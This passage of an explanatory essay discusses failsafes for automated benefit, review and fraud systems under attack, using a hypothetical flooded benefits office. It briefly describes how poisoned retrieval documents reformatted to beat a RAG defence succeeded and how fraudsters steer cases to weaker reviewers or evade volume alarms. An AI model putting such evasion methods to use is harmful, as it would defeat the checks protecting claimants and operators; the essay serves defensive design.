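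American federal agencies already have such duties. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets federal benefits. Where practicable, the AI must have a failsafe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Agencies must also, where appropriate, give people harmed by a decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless it gets a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind states that run their own systems for unemployment benefits or food aid.

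Neither the AI Act nor the memorandum specifies whether a system should pay or refuse when it can no longer decide. The memorandum comes closer to an answer because its failsafe is meant to minimise harm, and stopping every payment is unlikely to do that for people who live on the money.

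## Failsafes for systems under attack

A failsafe limits harm once the operator can no longer trust the main system. It has to work during an attack, when staff have little time and poor information. The operator therefore needs to plan how to notice the attack, limit the damage, decide doubtful cases and repair its mistakes. The adversary can respond at every stage, sometimes by using the defence itself to do harm.

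### Noticing the attack

The simplest alarm counts claims. The hypothetical benefits office flags about 670 claims in an ordinary week, so nobody would overlook the 3,370 flags in the week of the flood. But a factory closure can also produce a sudden rush of honest claims, so a volume alarm should prompt staff to review the claims and shouldn't trigger refusals by itself.

A patient adversary can avoid setting off a volume alarm by adding fakes gradually. Suppose the alarm sounds when weekly flags rise more than 20% above the average of the previous four weeks. If the adversary adds enough fakes to raise the total by 7% a week, each week's total is only about 18% above that average, so flags can double in about ten weeks without setting off the alarm. An alarm set at staff's capacity of 700 reviews would sound in the first week, when flags reach 717.

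Pattern alarms flag details that many claims share, such as a phone number or a turn of phrase. Such repetition exposed the ghost-student rings, but a careful ring can vary any detail that is easy to change. Operators can also monitor for inputs unlike those the model learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews these monitors for machines such as self-driving cars. One example is a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The paper describes planning the response to an alert before deployment, including what to do immediately and how to fix the cause.

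A monitor like this would miss fake claims that closely copy honest ones, because the forms look the same as before and only the chance that such a form is fraudulent has changed. Random audits can still detect these claims.

The office has 30 spare reviews a week and could use them on unflagged claims, of which about 0.2% are normally fraudulent. In an ordinary week, 30 audits have a 6% chance of finding a fraud. If an adversary sends 500 fakes a week that all avoid a flag, the chance rises to 80%. Finding a fraud two weeks in a row would be strong evidence of an attack, because it would happen by chance only about once in 250 times. However, these audits would use up all the office's spare reviews.

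Audits also show operators outcomes that their own decisions would otherwise hide. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (2026) proposes that software decide only the kinds of cases where recent random audits support automation, and that analysts decide the rest. But audits take time to produce results, so an adversary can behave well for a month and change tactics once the operator has automated the decision.

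Operators should also test detectors against attackers who know how the detectors work. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with a three-layer defence for AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. One layer screened documents as they entered the collection, another ranked the retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seemed, and the last compared answers from three language models. Against a standard attack that plants false documents, the defence cut the attacker's success rate from 79% to 1%.

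The researchers then changed only the formatting of the false documents. All 500 tested got past the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. The remaining layers failed together because they relied on the same false documents. Agreement among the three models reached 96% in a test where almost every attack succeeded. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it ran three checks on one application form. Asking the tax authority about the claimant's income would add independent evidence.

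### Limiting the damage

An operator can slow an attack before identifying who is responsible by setting a rate limit, which caps how much each person or account can submit in a given time. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council as saying that a fairly small share of authors was sending many low-quality papers. Checking them could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

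Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily average grew by only about 1%. The cap limits how many papers each person submits, so the total can still rise if more people submit, and 21,076 people with two papers each could produce the October total. Because arXiv introduced the cap to share moderators' time more fairly, the waiting time for good papers would be a better test of it than total submissions.

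The cap applies only to the person who submits, so authors can get around it by submitting through someone else. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors do the submitting. An adversary with no co-authors could open another account instead, so a cap per account is only as strong as the check on new accounts. arXiv had already tightened that check in January, when it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one.

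Rate limits also restrict honest people. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap counts rejected papers and is set to suit its volunteers' time, even though researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. If the benefits office capped claims per address or device, it would slow down a fraud ring, but also people who live in the same hostel or apply from the same library computer.

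An overloaded operator can also drop or postpone less important work, which engineers call load shedding. SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, did this in November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that it turned away papers about AI models for about three months, though it accepted some empirical research on AI in society. SocArXiv wanted to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy, but the pause also shut out honest authors who worked on that topic. An adversary can get around load shedding by imitating work that the operator won't drop. For example, if a benefits office postpones everything except emergencies, people who file fake claims will soon describe emergencies.

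A narrower measure is to freeze the input under attack and let the rest of the system run. Suppose a restaurant has 200 reviews that average 4.5 stars, and a viral video about it brings in 300 one-star reviews, which lower the average to 2.4. If the platform stops accepting reviews after the first 20 of these, the average falls only to 4.2, and it returns to 4.5 once staff remove those 20.

Yelp's suspensions of posting work this way. In the United States in 2025, Yelp put more than 1,190 alerts on pages that had received a rush of reviews not based on first-hand experience, and another 266 on pages of businesses involved in accusations of discrimination. The total was 58% higher than the 920 alerts it reported for 2024, and the number of reviews it removed rose from about 57,000 to more than 80,000. Yelp doesn't say how many of the alerts came with a suspension of posting.

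Google announced a similar response for Maps in April 2026 (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). After a sudden spike in spam reviews, Google will remove the fakes, pause new reviews, alert the business owner and show a banner telling customers why they can't post. A fast pause should weaken scammers who post fake one-star reviews and demand money to take them down, because they can no longer threaten to post more.

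The game store Steam has taken a milder approach since 2019. When its staff confirm that a flood of reviews is off-topic, Steam excludes all reviews posted in that period, even honest ones, from the game's score. The reviews stay on the page, so players can still read them and Steam can reverse the decision without asking anyone to write a review again.

Adversaries can also trigger a freeze on purpose. A restaurant that has just given 50 customers food poisoning could buy a burst of obviously fake reviews so that the platform stops posting reviews before the real complaints arrive. The platform can make this less rewarding by continuing to collect reviews during the freeze and counting the genuine ones afterwards.

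### Passing on doubtful cases

A model can also abstain, which means that it refuses to decide a case and passes it to another procedure. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for this in papers of 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong decision cost 1 and passing on the case cost *d*. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, deciding has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the model should decide only when

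*p* ≥ 1 − *d*.

If a mistake costs £1,000 and a review costs £50, *d* is 0.05, and the model should decide only when its decision has at least a 95% chance of being correct.

In a benefits office the two mistakes have different costs. As before, let *q* be the probability of fraud and *L* the loss from paying a fraudulent claim. Let *W* be the harm of refusing an honest claim and *R* the cost of passing a claim to staff. Paying costs *qL* on average and refusing costs (1 − *q*)*W*, so passing the claim on is cheapest when

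*R*/*L* < *q* < 1 − *R*/*W*.

With *L* at £1,000, *W* at £4,000 and *R* at £100, the model pays when the chance of fraud is below 10%, refuses when it is above 97.5%, and passes everything in between to staff. If overload doubles *R* to £200, these limits move to 20% and 95%. An attack therefore increases both automatic payments and automatic refusals. An office that lets only staff refuse claims has to remove the upper limit.

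Chow's rule ignores how good the next decision-maker is, but *learning to defer* takes this into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model both to make predictions and to choose which cases to leave to an expert. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a case and the expert has a 60% chance, the model should decide the case despite its uncertainty.

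The best expert also has limited time. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) estimate how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on each case, then assign cases to minimise the total cost of errors within everyone's workload. Suppose Maya gets 95% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones right, while Tom gets 94% and 60%. If there are 100 cases of each kind and each analyst can take 100, giving Maya the hard ones produces 10 + 6 = 16 errors, while giving her the easy ones produces 5 + 40 = 45. Alves and colleagues tested their method on fraud detection with simulated analysts, so they couldn't observe how real analysts behave when tired or rushed.

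A system can handle a doubtful case by falling back on a simpler rule instead of sending it to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) considers ranking systems that can return to a default ranking when they are unsure. A shop that suspects a wave of fake reviews could rank products by last year's sales for a few days. The simpler rule is probably worse than the model in normal times, but it only has to be better during an attack. It should use data that the adversary hasn't been able to change. Even then, the seller of last year's bestseller would gain from an attack that forced the shop to switch, so operators should work out who benefits from a fallback before they adopt it.

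### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstention often helps other groups more than the group a model serves worst, even though one might expect the model to have low confidence on that group most often. The paper tested models on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. In one task, determining whether one sentence followed from another, abstaining on the half of cases with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. The gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In another task, identifying hair colour in photos of celebrities, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

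Abstaining when unsure lowers a model's accuracy if the model is wrong more often when it is confident. Suppose a model judges 100 hostel residents. It is confident about 60 of them but right about only 30 of those, and unsure about the other 40 but right about 30 of those. Its overall accuracy is 60%. If it abstains on the 40 it is unsure about, its accuracy on the rest is 50%.

Confident errors often come from shortcuts in the training data. A model that looks for fluid around the lungs in X-rays may learn to recognise the tube used to drain it, and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group if the model was first trained to be about equally accurate for each group. This requires the operator to know which group each person in the training data belongs to.

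*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines abstention under British discrimination law, including its effects on the people whose cases a model passes on. Lenders have less data on some groups, so a model would pass more of those groups' applications to loan officers, who would decide more slowly and without its help. Other people with similar creditworthiness would get faster and more consistent decisions. Sargeant and colleagues think it legally safer to show staff every score and mark the uncertain ones with a warning, but they haven't tested whether this leads to better decisions. They also assume nobody has manipulated the uncertainty estimates. That assumption fails during an attack, when a false score may influence staff despite the warning.

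*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also warns that abstention based on confidence disproportionately affects small groups. It proposes that a model abstain only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers. A group would then no longer face more abstentions merely because it is small.

Abstention rates can be similar across some groups but differ across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studies models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly, set to abstain in about 20% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender group, but it rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5–8 to 22–29% in years 9–11. Equal abstention rates would not guarantee equal accuracy, so an operator should measure both for each group.

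### The weaknesses of human review

Passing cases to staff helps only if they decide better than the model. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a model, makes that less likely. Sargeant and colleagues cite research showing that people accept a model's advice more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the advice is correct. An operator can reduce this effect by having reviewers record a decision before they see the model's score.

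The mix of cases can also affect reviewers. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained models on chest X-rays in which one of the two classes made up 3% of the examples. When the models passed on about 10% of all cases, they passed on 38% to 48% of that rare class. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They seem to have distrusted long runs of the same answer and switched to a wrong one.

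The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so the result may not apply to trained caseworkers. Research on airport screening has found a different error, in which people miss whatever is rare. Either error would be serious in the week of the flood, when about 85% of flagged claims are fraudulent. Some reviewers might approve fakes because they can't believe so many in a row are fraudulent, while others might overlook the few honest claims. The office should tell reviewers what share of claims to expect to be fraudulent, and measure their accuracy by including some claims whose correct answer it already knows.

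Reviewers can also run out of time. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud checks on instant payments, in which a suspicious payment goes through if no analyst reviews it before the hold expires. This deadline keeps honest customers from waiting indefinitely. But an adversary who floods the analysts with alerts can expect many fraudulent payments to go through unreviewed.

Adversaries may even prefer human review. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that alter a case so that the system sends it to a less accurate decision-maker, or to an accomplice who earns money from each case. Suppose a fraud model catches 90% of fake claims and a reviewer with three minutes per claim catches 70%. A fraudster who adds enough contradictory detail to lower the model's confidence and get the claim sent to the reviewer raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%.

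One defence is to include examples altered in this way when training the system that assigns cases. An operator should also measure how many fakes reviewers catch when busy, since their accuracy on a quiet day may be much higher. Assigning claims to reviewers at random makes it harder to steer a claim to an accomplice.

### Redesigning the benefits office

In the week of the flood, the office has 3,370 flagged claims and can review 700. An honest claimant may now wait about four weeks, which does £400 of harm at £100 a week. Under the hold-or-pay rule, the office should hold a claim only if the chance of fraud is above 400/1,400, or 29%. Since 85% of flagged claims are fraudulent, the rule seems to justify holding all of them.

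The office can do better by dividing the claims. Suppose 500 come from people with a verified payment history, meaning the office has confirmed their identity and paid them before without problems. The adversary's 3,000 invented claimants have no such history, so the only fraud among these 500 claims is ordinary fraud.

| | Verified payment history | No verified history | All flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
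| Honest claims | 450 | 40 | 490 |
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 2,830 | 2,880 |
| Chance of fraud | 10% | 99% | 85% |
| Decision | Pay provisionally | Hold for review | |

The office pays the first group immediately but keeps the right to check the claims later. At £1,000 each, the 50 fraudulent claims cost £50,000. Paying the 450 honest claimants without delay avoids £180,000 of harm.

The backlog also clears much faster. The office has 2,870 claims left to review and finishes the week with a backlog of 2,170. If it keeps paying people with a verified history, an ordinary week adds only about 170 claims, so the office can review 530 claims from the backlog each week and clear it in a little over four weeks instead of 89.

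Each extra week of provisional payment costs about £50,000 in fraud, so the office also needs a rule for when to stop. With a 10% chance of fraud, holding payment is better once the harm from delay falls below about £111. If delay causes £100 of harm a week, that is a wait of about eight days.

Forty honest claimants still have to wait, and many of them are probably new to the system, such as people who have just left school or arrived in the country. Giving everyone in the queue a £100 advance would send £283,000 to fraudsters, or about £7,000 for each honest person it helped. It would be cheaper for the office to let social workers and hostel managers vouch for people they know, and to review those claims first. The office would have to limit and audit the vouching, because some people would vouch falsely for money.

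An adversary who works out the new rule will stop inventing claimants and take over old accounts with genuine payment histories, for example by using stolen passwords. If the adversary submits 300 claims from such accounts and the model flags 270, the group with a verified history contains 450 honest claims and 320 fraudulent ones. The chance of fraud is now 42%, well above the limit, and the office loses £320,000 to avoid £180,000 of harm. About 145 stolen accounts are enough to make provisional payment no better than holding.

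The office can make stolen accounts less useful to thieves by sending provisional payments only to a bank account that has received the person's benefit before. The money then goes to the real owner unless a thief changes the bank details, in which case the claim goes back into the queue.

Under this rule, people who have just changed banks, perhaps because they have left a violent partner, lose the fast payment. The rule also lets an adversary who only wants to do harm push hundreds of honest people into the queue by changing the bank details on their accounts. The office could ignore a change until the account owner confirms it through an older phone number or in person, but this adds another delay for people who have lost their phone.

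The office also needs to find out when its rule has stopped working. Each week, it could review 50 randomly chosen provisional claims before paying the rest, which would take staff less than half a day. About five of the 50 would normally be fraudulent, compared with about 21 during the attack on old accounts. If the office suspended provisional payment whenever it found 15 or more, it would do so by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks, and it would catch this attack in its first week about 96% of the time. The reviews would lengthen the time to clear the original backlog from just over four weeks to just under five.

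The office could suspend the rule without holding everyone's payments. It could keep paying people whose phone number, password and bank account have all stayed the same for a year.

### Restoring service and repairing decisions

Recovery is easier if the operator has chosen measures it can undo, such as holding a claim instead of refusing it, or hiding a seller's listing instead of deleting it. Staff should also record which rule produced each decision, so they can find every case affected by a rule that turns out to be wrong.

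The operator should then reopen those cases itself, because many of the people it harmed will never appeal. Back payment alone may not repair the damage. A claimant who receives £1,000 four weeks late, after paying £60 in late-rent charges and £40 in overdraft fees, is still £100 worse off. Compensation for such costs also attracts fraud, so the operator should pay it only on claims that have passed a review. If it has overpaid someone by mistake, it can recover the money in instalments or write off small amounts. Demanding everything back at once can push families into serious debt, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

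Staff also have to remove the attack's claims from the data before they retrain the model. Of the 2,870 claims without a verified history, 2,830 were fraudulent, so training on them would make the model biased against newcomers, as happened with hostel residents in the earlier example. An adversary may hope that staff miss some, because a single week of fakes could then make the office suspicious of new claimants for years.

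The return to normal rules needs its own conditions. If the office starts its emergency rules when the expected wait passes two weeks and ends them as soon as it falls below that, an adversary can switch them on and off with small bursts of claims. Ending them only after the wait has stayed under eight days for two weeks makes this harder. The adversary can still attack again as soon as normal rules return, so staff should keep the random audits running after the queue clears.

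Operators should practise these switches before they need them. In 2011 Netflix described Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A benefits office could turn off its fraud model for a morning and have staff work from the simpler rule. It might discover that only one manager has permission to release provisional payments, or that the list of verified bank accounts is six months old. The office should keep the drill dates secret, because anyone who knows them can submit fraudulent claims while the model is off.
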